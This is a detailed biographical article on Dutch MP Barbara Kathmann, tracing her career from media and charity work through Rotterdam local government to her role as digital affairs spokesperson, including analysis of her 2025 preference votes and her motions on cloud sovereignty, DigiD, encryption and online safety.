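# Barbara Kathmann: career and work as digital affairs spokesperson in the Dutch parliament

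## Education, media work and Rotterdam politics before 2021

Barbara Kathmann (born in Rotterdam on 12 May 1978) is a Dutch politician who entered the House of Representatives for the Labour Party (PvdA) on 31 March 2021 and has sat there since. She has belonged to Progressief Nederland (PRO) since 2026. PublicSpaces' *Barbara Kathmann*, a speaker page for a Dutch internet conference, lists her as PRO's spokesperson on digital affairs, covering digital rights, responsible AI, online safety and public oversight of large technology companies. In early November 2026 she was about to submit a bill against the addictive algorithms that keep people scrolling, according to NPO Radio 1's *Politiek met Kee en PRO over verslavende algoritmes en het trage Brussel* (2026).

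The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected, 150-seat lower house of the Dutch parliament. Its members vote on bills, including ones they propose themselves, and question the government. Standing committees do much of the detailed work. Each follows one policy field and debates it with the responsible ministers and state secretaries, the junior members of the government who run part of a ministry. The Committee for Digital Affairs dates from April 2021. According to Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, the House created it because members had been discussing digital subjects piecemeal, so the broader risks, opportunities and social values received too little attention. The committee had 34 members and 30 substitutes when its second chair, Roelien Kamminga, took over.

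Each party divides policy fields among its MPs, and each MP is the party's spokesperson on the subjects in their portfolio. The party assigns these portfolios itself and can change them at any time. Kathmann received digital affairs after the November 2023 election, when she was 45 and had worked for more than twenty years, mostly in other fields.

### Studies and first jobs

Most of the evidence for Kathmann's career before 2021 comes from her CV in the Rotterdam city council archive, *Personalia & Profiel*, and her official biography from the Dutch House of Representatives, *Barbara Kathmann*. The CV is undated but looks back on four years in the council, which places it around 2018. Both documents are good evidence for her posts and training. They are less reliable for exact years, which differ in several places, and neither explains why she later moved into digital policy.

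The two documents agree on Kathmann's education. She studied law at Utrecht University from 1997 to 1999, then switched to the history of international relations there and finished in 2007. Her CV places the courses and an internship between 1999 and 2003 and the thesis in 2007, by which time she had been working for years. The programme included the law of international organisations and international economic relations. Neither document mentions a law degree, so she probably did not complete one. They also mention no technical training.

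She took her first listed job in 1999, the year she changed course. Until 2004 she was an account manager at the Bureau voor Managementondersteuning, a management consultancy in Zeist, where she did back-office tasks for companies and associations and organised annual conferences and members' meetings. One of the two clients she names is the software company Oracle, but she doesn't describe any software work.

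In 2004 she moved to LLiNK, a small, idealistic broadcaster, where she worked as senior editor, presenter and reporter and made programmes for the public station Radio 1. The Dutch House of Representatives gives 2005 as her starting year, possibly because LLiNK joined the public broadcasting system that year. Her job ended in 2010, the year LLiNK went off the air because the public broadcasting organisation NPO would no longer carry its programmes.

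Kathmann also started doing voice work at LLiNK, first as the broadcaster's own voice and soon as the regular announcer for the television channel Nederland 3. She then set up a one-woman business, Praatgraag (roughly "fond of talking"), to record commercials, documentaries and company films. Kathmann dates this work from 2006, while the House biography dates it from 2010. After LLiNK she spent about a year as an editor and director at CCCP, a television and advertising agency.

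### Charities for children

Kathmann volunteered alongside these jobs from her early twenties. From 2001 to 2005 she was secretary of Stichting Angels, which raised money for small aid projects around the world. She then held the same post from 2006 to 2012 at a foundation that supports street children in Cartagena, Colombia.

In 2010 Kathmann co-founded Stichting Jarige Job, the charity for which she is best known. It gives birthday boxes to children whose families cannot afford a celebration. Each box holds a present, a cake, decorations and treats to hand out. By her account, the idea came after a birthday party for a baby who had been given two bicycles but could not yet walk. She then read in the newspaper that the SCP, the Dutch government's social research institute, had found that tens of thousands of children had no birthday party because their families could not afford one. Kathmann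 reported that by about 2018 the foundation was handing out 7,000 boxes a month. It also produced school lessons about poverty and involved people who had difficulty finding work. She was its director until 2012 and chaired it until 2013.

Two further posts made charity work her main occupation. In 2011 and 2012 she set up and ran the Rotterdam branch of Nederland Cares, which recruits professionals from companies to volunteer for groups such as elderly people, migrants and the homeless. In 2012 she joined the new foundation of Giovanni van Bronckhorst, the Rotterdam footballer who had captained the Dutch national team. Both career lists give her title as director from 2012, but she appears to have started as project manager and become director later. The foundation's main programme, S.V. GIO, offered twenty weeks of after-school sport and lessons to children in the last two years of primary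 school who had fallen behind, and involved their parents. Kathmann stayed at the foundation until she joined the city executive in 2018.

In all these jobs, she addressed unequal chances among children and adults in one city by bringing companies, volunteers and public bodies together around practical schemes. She worked on the same subject, in the same way, as a local politician.

### The Rotterdam council and the 2018 campaign

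Kathmann joined the Rotterdam city council on 27 March 2014. She had been second on the PvdA's list and became deputy leader of its council group. She covered the environment, sustainability, traffic and transport, but not digital policy.

In September 2017 the party made her its lead candidate for the municipal election of March 2018. She campaigned on reducing inequality by creating jobs. The profile at the top of Kathmann's CV closely matches that campaign. Its motto, that whoever cannot share cannot multiply either, is a pun on the Dutch *delen*, which means both "to share" and "to divide". In the profile she writes that many people in Rotterdam felt insecure because of flexible work, rapid technological change and climate change, and she promises good jobs in a green and fair economy. Technology thus appears in her political writing by about 2018, but only briefly, as a cause of worry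 about work, and without any proposal.

She won re-election and led the PvdA group for a few months while the parties negotiated a coalition. On 5 July 2018 she gave up her council seat to become an alderwoman.

### Alderwoman for the economy, neighbourhoods and small centres

The mayor and aldermen (*wethouders*) form the executive of a Dutch city. Each alderman has a policy area, but the executive takes formal decisions as a body, which makes it hard to credit a measure to one alderman. Kathmann was responsible for the economy, neighbourhoods and "small centres", the outlying communities within the municipality such as Hook of Holland.

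Kathmann's neighbourhood work included a proposal in May 2019 about an outside chair for the district committee of Oud-Mathenesse/Witte Dorp, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Besluit tot benoeming van een externe voorzitter in het wijkcomité* (2019), a notice in the city gazette. The committee had asked for an outside chair, and the city was experimenting at the time with elected district councils and with a committee drawn by lot. She was also responsible for preparing the terminal at Hook of Holland, which has a ferry to England, for a no-deal Brexit, when new checks on meat, fish and flowers could cause traffic jams.

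Her most persistent subject was empty shops. In November 2018 *De Telegraaf* reported on a pilot to turn about 90 retail properties into homes. The reasoning was that Rotterdam had more shop space than shopkeepers wanted and too few homes, so a vacant shop in a weak location could be more useful as a home. The figure of 90 comes from press coverage, not a city evaluation, and describes the size of the pilot, not necessarily the number of homes people eventually moved into. In early 2021 about 10% of the city's shop premises, nearly 700, stood empty, so 90 conversions would equal roughly one in eight of those vacant premises.

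A year after the pilot, she turned from single buildings to whole shopping areas. Press reports from November 2019 credit her with founding a taskforce to reduce the number of shopping areas and shrink others. Taskforce Retail's *Samen werken aan aantrekkelijke plekken voor ondernemen, ontmoeten en beleven* (2021), however, describes the taskforce as a joint initiative that the city, shopkeepers and property owners set up in 2019. The city's economic department already ran an action programme for shops. The three parties set up the taskforce because shopkeepers and property owners wanted other departments to pay attention too, and because the city's efforts mostly worked only where owners and shopkeepers joined in. It had separate lines of work on innovation, organisation, property, marketing and a long-term vision.

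The draft vision appeared in April 2021, two months after Kathmann had left, with a statement by her successor, Roos Vermeij. It covers about seventy shopping areas and proposes turning them from places with only shops into mixed districts with homes, culture, cafés and workplaces. Some would no longer have much retail. Taskforce Retail expected the pandemic to add between 640 and 1,250 empty premises to the existing 700 and to eliminate between 5,300 and 10,900 jobs. Kathmann can take credit for helping to start this work, but its success depended on what others did after 2021.

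Within days of the national closure of cafés and restaurants because of COVID-19 in March 2020, Kathmann and the alderman for finance announced that businesses and self-employed people could postpone payment of their local taxes. They still owed the full amount but could keep the cash while their income was down, and the city bore the delay and the risk that some firms would fail before they paid. Later that year, she was also involved in the city's economic recovery plan, which combined a retraining programme for workers with €233 million for seven construction projects that would add green space to the city. The whole executive was responsible for the plan, and her exact share in it is unclear.

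### Digital work in the city

Kathmann's involvement with digital policy began in this period, several years before it became her portfolio in The Hague. The first clear evidence is her foreword to the city's annual economic survey, *Economische Verkenning Rotterdam 2019* (2019). She calls digitalisation the basis of the transition to an energy-neutral and circular economy and says she wants to promote it above all among small and medium-sized firms. She also asks how the city can remain inclusive as it grows, but she makes only a general call to use technological developments to meet the challenges of growth and does not link inclusiveness to digital technology specifically.

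Later in 2019 the city presented CENT-R, a modular street mast, at a trade fair in Barcelona. The mast could hold lighting, car chargers, 5G equipment, cameras and sensors for air and sound, and the city planned to try out three of them in the Reyeroord district. The trade site Pitane Blue quotes Kathmann on the city's ambition to be a "digital example city by 2025". She added that the pilot would first show what was technically possible, and that discussions with people and organisations in the district about matters such as safety and data management would follow. The cameras and sensors raise questions about privacy, which she proposed at the time to address through consultation after the demonstration, whereas she now proposes legal limits on technology companies.

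During the pandemic, Rotterdam put some money into its small-firm policy. Under Gemeente Rotterdam's *Subsidieregeling Digitaliseringsvouchers micro en klein MKB* (2020), firms with 2 to 49 workers could apply for a voucher to help them keep selling while the rules restricted contact with customers. The city paid half the cost of digital products, improvements or up to eight hours of advice, to a maximum of €2,500 per firm. Hardware and advertising did not qualify. The scheme was capped at €200,000, enough for 80 firms at the full amount, in a city with thousands of small businesses. The executive adopted it on 27 October 2020 on a proposal from the director of urban development, and Kathmann's name does not appear in the text. The subject fell within her portfolio, but the scheme is weaker evidence of her personal views than the foreword she signed.

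The city set out its digital aims most broadly a month later, at an online event on 27 November 2020. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Save the Date* (2020) announced a talk show in which Kathmann would discuss with professors, companies and city staff what Rotterdam had to do to become a model digital city by 2025. The university and the city presented digitalisation as a boost for business and employment, and wrote that the city had a duty to ensure it led to equal opportunities. The discussions covered inclusion in the digital city, working in the digital economy and digital health care. The programme sheet from Erasmus University Rotterdam (2020) also lists a debate on "digital rules of the game", the values and guidelines that should apply in Rotterdam, and the launch of a platform of local companies and organisations.

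By the end of 2020, her agenda therefore covered inclusion and public values as well as economic growth. Inclusion and public values were topics for discussion, while the documented spending went to firms that wanted to sell online. As alderwoman she mainly encouraged people and businesses to adopt digital technology. This gave her some practical knowledge of the subject, but it does not by itself explain why she later specialised in it, or whether she or the party made that choice.

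The day before the online event, the newspaper *AD* reported that she would leave for national politics. She stepped down as alderwoman on 13 February 2021 to campaign for the House from seventh place on the PvdA's list.

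## Three elections, three list positions and the 2025 preference votes

Kathmann was elected to the House in March 2021 from seventh place on the PvdA list, when the party won nine seats. She has stood twice since then, each time from a lower place on the list and with more personal votes.

| Election | List | Her place | Her votes | Seats for the list | What won her the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
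| March 2021 | PvdA | 7 | 4,780 | 9 | List order |
| November 2023 | GroenLinks-PvdA | 18 | 10,665 | 25 | List order |
| October 2025 | GroenLinks-PvdA | 32 | 29,633 | 20 | Preference votes |

In the first two elections, Kathmann was high enough on the list to win a seat regardless of her personal votes. In 2025, GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Green Left and Labour parties, placed her 32nd and won only 20 seats. She returned to the House because enough people voted for her personally.

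Staatscourant's *Model P 22-1, Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag* (2025) records the session on 7 November at which the Electoral Council (Kiesraad) established the official result of the 2025 election. It confirms her total and breaks it down by the country's 20 constituencies, which makes it possible to test some of the explanations for her success.

### How a candidate can overtake the list

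A Dutch voter chooses one candidate on one party's list. The vote counts towards both the party's seats and the candidate's own total. Voters without a favourite usually choose the party leader, so a preference vote generally means a vote for someone lower on the list. Preference votes are common among GroenLinks-PvdA voters. In 2025 the list's leader, Frans Timmermans, received 519,850 of its 1,352,163 votes, so about 62% of its voters chose someone else. About 5% of PVV voters chose someone other than their leader, Geert Wilders.

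The Electoral Council turns the votes into a list of MPs in four steps:

1. It divides all valid votes by the 150 seats. In 2025 this gave 10,571,990 ÷ 150 = 70,479.93, the electoral quota (*kiesdeler*), which is the price of one seat.
2. It divides each list's votes by the quota. GroenLinks-PvdA had enough for 19 full seats. Eleven seats remained nationally, and the Council gave these one at a time to the list that would then have the most votes per seat. GroenLinks-PvdA received one, for a total of 20.
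3. Within each list, candidates with more than a quarter of the quota take seats first, in order of their personal votes. A quarter of the quota was 17,619.98, so a candidate needed 17,620 votes.
4. The remaining seats go to the other candidates in list order.

Preference votes therefore affect who gets a list's seats, but not how many seats the list gets. A candidate who passes the threshold on a list without seats is not elected.

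Eleven GroenLinks-PvdA candidates passed the threshold. Seven of them were in the top eight and would have won seats anyway. The other four were Fatihya Abdi (24th), Mikal Tseggai (25th), Lisa Vliegenthart (27th) and Kathmann. The remaining nine seats went to candidates in list order, ending with number 16. Numbers 17 to 20 missed out because those four had overtaken them.

Kathmann's 29,633 votes equalled 42% of the quota and exceeded the threshold by 12,013. Only the six candidates at the top of the list received more votes. If she had missed the threshold, she would have been twelfth in line for a vacancy. Her 2023 total was almost 7,000 votes below the 2025 threshold.

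### NerdVote and the digital explanation

The party placed her 32nd on its list, which made her unlikely to return to parliament. When it published the list in August 2025, polls gave it between 25 and 29 seats, according to Dutch News' *Moorman most prominent new face as GL-PvdA opts for experience* (2025). Even with 29 seats, she would have been three places short.

The NerdVote campaign, an online platform that points voters to candidates with technical expertise, tried to correct this kind of ranking. Its driving force is Bert Hubert, founder of the software company PowerDNS and a former regulator of the Dutch intelligence services. Computer Weekly's *Dutch voters grasp digital urgency better than their politicians* credits a large preference vote campaign with returning Kathmann to the House and describes her as a vocal advocate of digital rights and sovereignty.

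Hubert blames the influential party veterans who draw up the lists. He says they try to balance many interests, such as the cultural sector and the Dutch Caribbean, and eventually run out of places. According to him, the candidate left off is usually the technical one, because none of the veterans in any party has a feel for the subject. He says they see technology as they see sewerage, as something important that they prefer to keep underground.

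Hanneke van der Werf, an MP for the liberal party D66 who has long worked on digital policy, made a practical argument for keeping experienced digital specialists. At a debate before the election, she said a new group of digital spokespeople would cause long delays in The Hague.

Hubert's account fits Kathmann's fall from 18th to 32nd, but there is little evidence that it holds as a general rule. D66 put Van der Werf ninth, and the conservative-liberal VVD put Queeny Rajkowski, who spoke for it at the same debate, twelfth. Both places were high enough to win seats in list order. Dutch News reported that GroenLinks-PvdA also demoted other sitting MPs, with Raoul White falling from 21st to 30th and Glimina Chakor from 23rd to 35th. Neither was the party's digital spokesperson. The list also had to make room for newcomers such as Marjolein Moorman in sixth place. The party may well have undervalued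 Kathmann's subject, but since it demoted several MPs at once, the list doesn't show that this was why she fell.

Hubert bases his claim that technically minded voters saved her seat on an early analysis of the results. He said that about 1% of all voters in university cities such as Utrecht, Leiden and Delft chose Kathmann. Computer Weekly calls this evidence anecdotal. Its article, written before the official count, gave her "over 25,000" votes, while Hubert said 30,000. The official total is much closer to Hubert's figure, but both estimates are well above the threshold she needed for her seat.

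The official record gives results by constituency rather than by city, and the Utrecht and Leiden constituencies are far larger than the cities they are named after. Kathmann received 0.47% of all valid votes in the Utrecht constituency and 0.36% in the Leiden constituency, compared with 0.28% nationally. These figures are compatible with Hubert's 1% in the two cities, but they do not confirm it.

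Her best result was in Rotterdam, with 4,568 votes or 1.6% of the total, probably because people there knew her as a former alderwoman. Without her votes in the Rotterdam, Utrecht and Leiden constituencies, she would still have had 18,155 from the rest of the country, enough for a seat.

To have saved her seat, NerdVote would have had to bring her at least 12,014 votes that she would not otherwise have received. Her votes came from across the country, with only 6,910 from the Utrecht and Leiden constituencies combined, so a "nerd factor" in those university cities could not have been enough on its own. A national online campaign could have brought in enough votes, but there are no published figures on how many people followed NerdVote's advice.

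The evidence is even weaker for Computer Weekly's view that her result was a message from the electorate as a whole. About one voter in 357 chose Kathmann, and the preference rule allows a small, motivated group to elect an MP without any wider shift in opinion. *Veelstemmig*, the public report by Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues on the Dutch national voter study of the 2025 election, found that voters broadly gave priority to housing and health care.

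### Votes for a specialist or votes for a woman

Kathmann's preference votes may also have an explanation unrelated to technology, since many voters on the left use their preference vote to get more women into the House. Erasmus Magazine's *Enough preference votes for former student Mikal ‘Internship allowance’ Tseggai* (2025) reported that five women won seats in 2025 that list order would not have given them, and that four of them were on the GroenLinks-PvdA list. Kathmann was one of these four.

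Leiden University's *Who would be in the House of Representatives*, an opinion article from the days after the election, describes this pattern using data from 2023. For five parties, it compares the top 25 candidates with those who would be in the top 25 if personal votes alone decided the order. The number of women would rise from 14 to 20 for GroenLinks-PvdA and from 13 to 15 for D66, and stay at 14 for the VVD. It would also rise for the PVV, but few PVV voters cast a preference vote.

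The exercise shows that women on Kathmann's list had an advantage before NerdVote became a factor in her re-election. It cannot show why people voted for her in 2025, because the data are from the previous election and the article uses only the candidate lists for the Amsterdam constituency. According to the article, a clear conclusion would require research over several elections. Kathmann is also not in the article's table of women who would have risen sharply in 2023. Daniëlle Hirsch and Chakor are, and Hirsch entered the House on preference votes that year from 27th place. In 2025 Hirsch received 9,583 votes and Chakor 5,632, and neither won a seat. Voters who want more women in the House evidently do not support all of them equally, or the same ones each time.

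In the official 2025 results, the women in 29th, 31st and 35th place received between 3,800 and 5,700 votes each, so being a woman does not come close to explaining Kathmann's total. Kathmann received more than five times as many votes as Chakor, who was also a sitting MP whom the party had demoted. White, a man in the same situation, received 1,852. Something about Kathmann, or about the campaign for her, must have attracted the rest of her votes.

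However, Vliegenthart, whom Computer Weekly does not name among the digital candidates, received 24,939 votes from 27th place. Outside Rotterdam she had almost as many votes as Kathmann, 24,014 to 25,065, and in the Utrecht constituency she had slightly more, 4,296 to 4,093. A high score around a university city is therefore weak evidence of a technical vote, because many people there vote for GroenLinks-PvdA and choose a candidate other than its leader.

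The two motives can also work together. Someone who has already decided to vote for a woman low on the list still has to choose one, and a recommendation from NerdVote or a known record on digital rights could settle the matter. For such a voter it makes little sense to ask which motive was the real one. It would still be possible to estimate how much the campaign added, with three kinds of data:

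- A survey of people who voted for Kathmann, asking why they chose her, whether they had seen NerdVote's advice and whom they would have chosen otherwise.
- A comparison of all the candidates NerdVote recommended with similar candidates it did not. Men in low places would be the most informative, because the wish to elect more women could not explain their votes.
- Results by polling station, to see whether Kathmann outperformed Vliegenthart and Abdi near technical universities and in districts where many people work in IT.

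The national voter study does not fill this gap. Huijsmans and colleagues questioned more than 6,000 people before and after the election, but none of the study's twelve chapters is devoted to preference voting, and its main findings concern the choice of a party rather than a candidate. Even a direct question about candidates would have been of little use, because a representative sample of 6,000 voters would include only about 17 who voted for Kathmann.

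The most likely explanation is that the list's voters often support women placed low on it, Kathmann had a recognisable subject, a campaign told people she was about to lose her seat, and her home city gave her some extra support. The available figures do not show whether she would have passed the threshold without NerdVote.

### From GroenLinks-PvdA to Progressief Nederland

Kathmann won her 2023 and 2025 seats on a joint list of the PvdA and GroenLinks while remaining a PvdA member. The two parties were already planning to merge by the 2025 election. In June 2025, about 88% of the PvdA members who voted and 89% of the GroenLinks members who voted supported founding a new party together.

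GroenLinks and the PvdA presented the new party's name, Progressief Nederland (PRO), on 26 March 2026. Their joint group in the House adopted the name on 9 June. Four days later, at a congress in 's-Hertogenbosch, members of both parties voted by more than 95% to dissolve them and merge, and the merger took effect on 1 July. Kathmann therefore changed party through the merger, not by defecting, and kept the seat she had won in October 2025. The group still has 20 members.

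## Portfolios, committees and parliamentary work since 2021

Kathmann already handled digital affairs for the PvdA before the November 2023 election, after which she became spokesperson for the joint GroenLinks-PvdA group. Wikipedia dates her digital portfolio only to the period after the election.

Kathmann joined the Committee for Digital Affairs when it started in spring 2021. Membership alone is weak evidence that she specialised in the subject, because members and substitutes together made up more than 40% of the Tweede Kamer. According to Computable, the PvdA, which had nine MPs, filled two of the permanent places with Kathmann and Attje Kuiken. Kathmann also spoke for the PvdA in the committee's debate on the 2023 budget, which is stronger evidence. By spring 2023, the committee's agenda also included the follow-up to a motion in which she and others had asked for an integrated plan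 on sustainability.

ECP, a Dutch platform where companies, public bodies and civil society groups discuss the information society, named her the most digitally aware MP of 2023. According to ECP's *Juryrapport 2024* (2024), she won for her broad knowledge and for her work on digitalisation as a way to make the Dutch economy more sustainable, a link she had already made as alderwoman in 2019. The parliamentary election took place on 22 November 2023, so she must have won that year's title largely for work she did before it. She won again in 2024, when the jury called her a stable factor in the committee and the person to turn to on digital questions. The titles are good evidence of her reputation among people who follow digital policy, but not of the results of her work.

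Kathmann had been on the committee from the start, and in mid-2025 she called herself its longest-serving member. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD and Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, had also been there from the start and still took part in its debates in 2026. Unless their membership was interrupted, they have served as long as she has.

Kathmann's move into the digital affairs role is best described as gradual. She was a committee member from 2021, the PvdA's speaker on digital affairs by around the end of 2022, and spokesperson for a much larger parliamentary group after the 2023 election.

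In her first term she also worked on labour law, including an hourly minimum wage and the right to disconnect (an employee's right to ignore work messages outside working hours). She sat on the parliamentary inquiry into the gas extraction that had caused earthquakes in Groningen.

### Roles in the committee

| Term | Documented committee work |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Digital Affairs; Groningen inquiry |
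| 2023–2025 | Digital Affairs, including work as rapporteur on the digital rule of law |
| Since 2025 | Digital Affairs, including work as budget rapporteur and acting chair |

Kathmann and Jesse Six Dijkstra, then an MP for the centrist party NSC, were rapporteurs on the digital rule of law, which meant they studied the subject for the whole committee and reported back. In July 2025 they presented a report and a "digital test" for bills. Kathmann also joined the committee's working visit to Estonia in May 2025, which the Dutch House of Representatives paid for.

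She was also the committee's rapporteur on the 2026 budget. In the debate on 2 March 2026, El Boujdaini of D66 thanked her for this work and agreed with her criticism of the previous government's cost estimate for its digital strategy. El Boujdaini said the estimate lacked a justification for its figures, an order of priority and an overview of what existing budgets could cover.

Kathmann chaired that debate, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), although an MP named Dekker signed the report as the committee's chair. She handed the chair to Rajkowski while she spoke for her party, then took it back. She was therefore acting chair but not necessarily vice-chair, since other members can also stand in and there is no evidence that the committee elected her vice-chair. In the 2022–23 session, the committee chose Dekker-Abdulaziz as vice-chair, according to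 the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden*.

Much of her committee work consists of getting subjects onto the agenda. In May 2024, for example, she requested a separate debate on children's rights online, preferably before the summer (Tweede Kamer, *Commissie-regeling van werkzaamheden commissie Digitale Zaken*, 2024). She asked the government to send a new letter on the subject well in advance, with an update on one of her earlier motions and an overview of AI use in education.

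### Cloud dependence and DigiD

In 2024 Kathmann and Six Dijkstra published *Wolken aan de horizon* ("Clouds on the horizon"), an initiative note about the government's dependence on foreign cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing power in their own data centres. An initiative note is a policy paper that MPs submit for debate. It is not a bill, and its proposals need further steps to become policy.

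MPs usually take those steps through motions, which ask the government to do something but do not bind it in law. In the March 2026 budget debate Kathmann listed what the House had asked for in motions by her and her colleagues:

- The government should use its purchasing power to buy alternatives to the large technology companies.
- It should stop unnecessary moves to American clouds.
- It should have a plan B and an exit strategy for the systems that still depend on them.
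- It should build a secure government cloud with Dutch companies.
- By 2029, 30% of the government's cloud services should be in Dutch or European hands.

Willemijn Aerdts, who had been state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty for a week, intended to put a target in the government's revised cloud policy, which she expected to send to the House in the first half of 2026. However, she described the 30% motion as a demand to *store* cloud applications in the Netherlands. This is weaker than what Kathmann demanded, since an American company can also store data in a Dutch data centre.

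Aerdts promised stricter conditions on unnecessary moves to American clouds but left each ministry responsible for its own cloud policy and risk analysis. She accepted most of the plan B motion and said ministries would need a short-term exit plan wherever they faced a supplier or geopolitical risk. She warned that leaving too quickly could interrupt services. The motions influenced the government's stated plans, but by March 2026 none of this showed that the government had become less dependent.

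DigiD, the login that people in the Netherlands use for government services, runs on systems of the company Solvinity, which faced a takeover. In February 2026, Kathmann asked the caretaker economics minister to give a group of experts the information they wanted about the takeover, and to share it with MPs before the House debated the takeover, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Commissie-regeling van werkzaamheden commissie Digitale Zaken* (2026).

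On 3 March the House adopted her motion on DigiD and other services that run on Solvinity. It called for their servers, storage, infrastructure and security to be kept in Dutch hands if possible, and otherwise in European ones. Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Telecomraad* (2026) records only the right-wing party JA21 as voting against, but a motion cannot stop a takeover by itself.

### A rating system for social media

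In the budget debate of 11 November 2024, Kathmann and Hanneke van der Werf of D66 submitted a motion on rating social media and large online platforms. It asked the government to develop an independent, transparent rating system with NICAM, the institute behind the Kijkwijzer, the Dutch age and content rating for films and television. The proposal was popular, but progress was slow.

The House voted on the motion seven months later, on 17 June 2025. Thirteen parties supported it, from the Socialist Party to the VVD and JA21, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Begrotingen BZK, JenV en EZ 2025 betreffende digitalisering* (2025).

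By March 2026, nine months after the vote, the motion had not produced a rating system, but officials had held exploratory talks with NICAM and several ministries. In late 2025 they had concluded that the work belonged with the education and health ministries, which already partly fund the existing Kijkwijzer. Aerdts expected to have news for the House before the summer and confirmed that the plans would cover WhatsApp.

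### Ons Digitaal Fundament and the votes of autumn 2025

Kathmann has used the cross-party paper *Ons Digitaal Fundament* ("Our digital foundation") to press for a central digital service for the government. She brought its recommendations to the debate of 29 September 2025 on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS), the shared plan for the digital systems of national, regional and local authorities.

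After that debate the Tweede Kamer adopted her motions to use the paper's recommendations and to create one digital service. It also adopted a motion she submitted with Six Dijkstra for an independent AI council, but rejected her proposal to widen the council that advises on the strategy.

Kathmann's proposals depended heavily on support from outside the left. Six parties supported the wider strategy council: her own group, the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, DENK, Volt and D66. The same six supported the AI council, along with NSC, the ChristenUnie, the conservative Christian SGP and the far-right PVV. Based on the 2023 election results, the supporters other than the PVV held at most 73 of the 150 seats, so the PVV's votes were decisive. Because the Dutch House usually votes by party group, these results show which parties agreed with her, but not what individual MPs thought.

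The government cannot simply ignore such a vote, even when it disagrees. In December 2025 it sent the House a plan to carry out motions from this debate that MPs had adopted against its advice.

### The budget debate of March 2026

The debate of 2 March 2026 gives the fullest picture of Kathmann's agenda. It came a week after the new government took office, and she submitted six motions at the end.

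The government advises on each motion before the vote. It can advise against a motion, call it premature or leave the judgement to the House, which means it has no serious objection. The MP who submitted a motion can also postpone the vote on it. The results below come from the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begrotingsonderdelen Digitalisering*.

| Request | Co-signers | Government's advice in the debate | 10 March 2026 |
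|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tax authority's VAT system in European hands | None | Premature | Held over |
| Develop a basic digital security package | Ceder (ChristenUnie) | Written advice to follow | Held over |
| Fund online-safety lessons for at least a year | Van den Berg (JA21), Dassen (Volt) | Premature | Held over |
| Defend end-to-end encryption and online privacy | Van den Berg | Left to the House | Adopted |
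| Draw up a multi-year digital agenda | Ceder | Left to the House | Adopted unanimously |
| Propose the state's contribution to the digital strategy | Van den Berg | Advised against | Rejected |

The two successful motions did not ask for new spending. The encryption motion asked the government to defend end-to-end encryption, which makes a message readable only to the sender and receiver, in all relevant Dutch and European legislation. Kathmann's alliances change with the subject. The CDA, the SGP and the ChristenUnie voted against this motion, although Ceder of the ChristenUnie had signed two of her others.

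Kathmann wanted a single multi-year agenda based on existing strategies and adopted motions. The vote for it was unanimous, but Aerdts accepted it only if she could respond with a letter that set out her main aims and connected the existing plans, because she did not want to commit herself to yet another agenda.

#### Who pays the €950 million

Eddie van Marum, Aerdts's predecessor on digital policy, had estimated that the digital strategy would cost about €950 million a year. The national government, other authorities and outside organisations were to share the cost, but nobody had settled how much the national government would pay. Kathmann wanted a proposal by budget day in September 2026.

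Aerdts advised against the motion because neither the coalition agreement nor the budgets of the two ministries involved contained extra money for the strategy. She said that public bodies were already paying for digitalisation from their own budgets, and that she would discuss with them how much of the plan they could carry out. She was willing to make the national contribution clearer, but would not commit to a form or a date.

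The House rejected the motion. El Boujdaini had shared Kathmann's criticism of the figures in committee eight days earlier, but D66 voted against the motion's deadline for solving the problem. D66 had won 26 seats in 2025, and its support would have given the motion a majority.

The House did unanimously adopt a related motion by El Boujdaini, which Kathmann co-signed. It called for a financial section in new digital projects and programmes so that MPs could see the costs more clearly. Aerdts warned that digital spending could not always be separated from other costs.

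#### A security package for citizens

Kathmann presented the security package as a digital first-aid kit. It would contain at least an ad blocker, a password manager, antivirus software and a VPN, which encrypts an internet connection. She proposed it after hackers stole the data of more than six million current and former customers of the telecoms company Odido. The government would develop the package with Dutch companies and offer it to everyone in one place. She argued that safety should not be left to the market if the market did not give people what they needed.

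Aerdts replied that companies already offered such packages, some partly free, and that the government should not compete with them. At first she left the motion to the House's judgment, on the understanding that it did not ask the government to do so. Rajkowski then pointed out that the text seemed to require a government VPN and ad blocker, and Zwinkels of the CDA asked who would pay. Aerdts promised a written answer instead.

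Aerdts answered on 2 July in Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), again leaving the motion to the House because Kathmann had confirmed in a debate on 26 June that companies themselves would offer the packages. Aerdts would discuss the packages' content and accessibility with the providers and report back before the Christmas recess. A vote on the motion was also due on 2 July, according to Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Oplegnota schriftelijke appreciatie Motie Kathmann en Ceder over Basispakket digitale veiligheid* (2026).

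Kathmann removed the government's objection by giving up the most ambitious part of her plan, a new package that the government itself would offer. Even if the House adopted the motion, the only firm commitment was to talk to companies that already sold these products.

#### One minister and one budget

Kathmann said she would have preferred a single minister for digital affairs. Instead, Aerdts was responsible for digital policy, and Eric van der Burg, state secretary at the interior ministry, for AI within government, information security and several public IT organisations. The justice minister handled cybersecurity, and a state secretary at the same ministry handled data protection.

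Kathmann asked why the government had split the work this way and requested the advice behind the decision. Aerdts said that civil servants had advised on the division before she took office and that she intended to make the advice public. Kathmann did not propose a motion calling for one minister, so the House never voted on the idea. She also asked for one digital budget, but Aerdts promised only to look into ways of giving MPs a better overview.

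#### Safety lessons and the VAT system

The motion on safety lessons concerned organisations such as HackShield, which makes games and teaching materials about online risks. Kathmann put the cost of developing HackShield's lessons at €250,000 a year and wanted several ministries to share it for at least one year. Aerdts first wanted to see an independent evaluation by Saxion University of Applied Sciences, due at the end of March. Kathmann later submitted an amended version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Kathmann c.s*, and the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* included the motion on the voting list for 23 June.

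The proposal also appears in *Veilig online* ("Safe online"), an initiative note by two former MPs, Rosemarijn Dral of the VVD and Marieke Koekkoek of Volt. Kathmann said in March that she would soon help defend it in the House.

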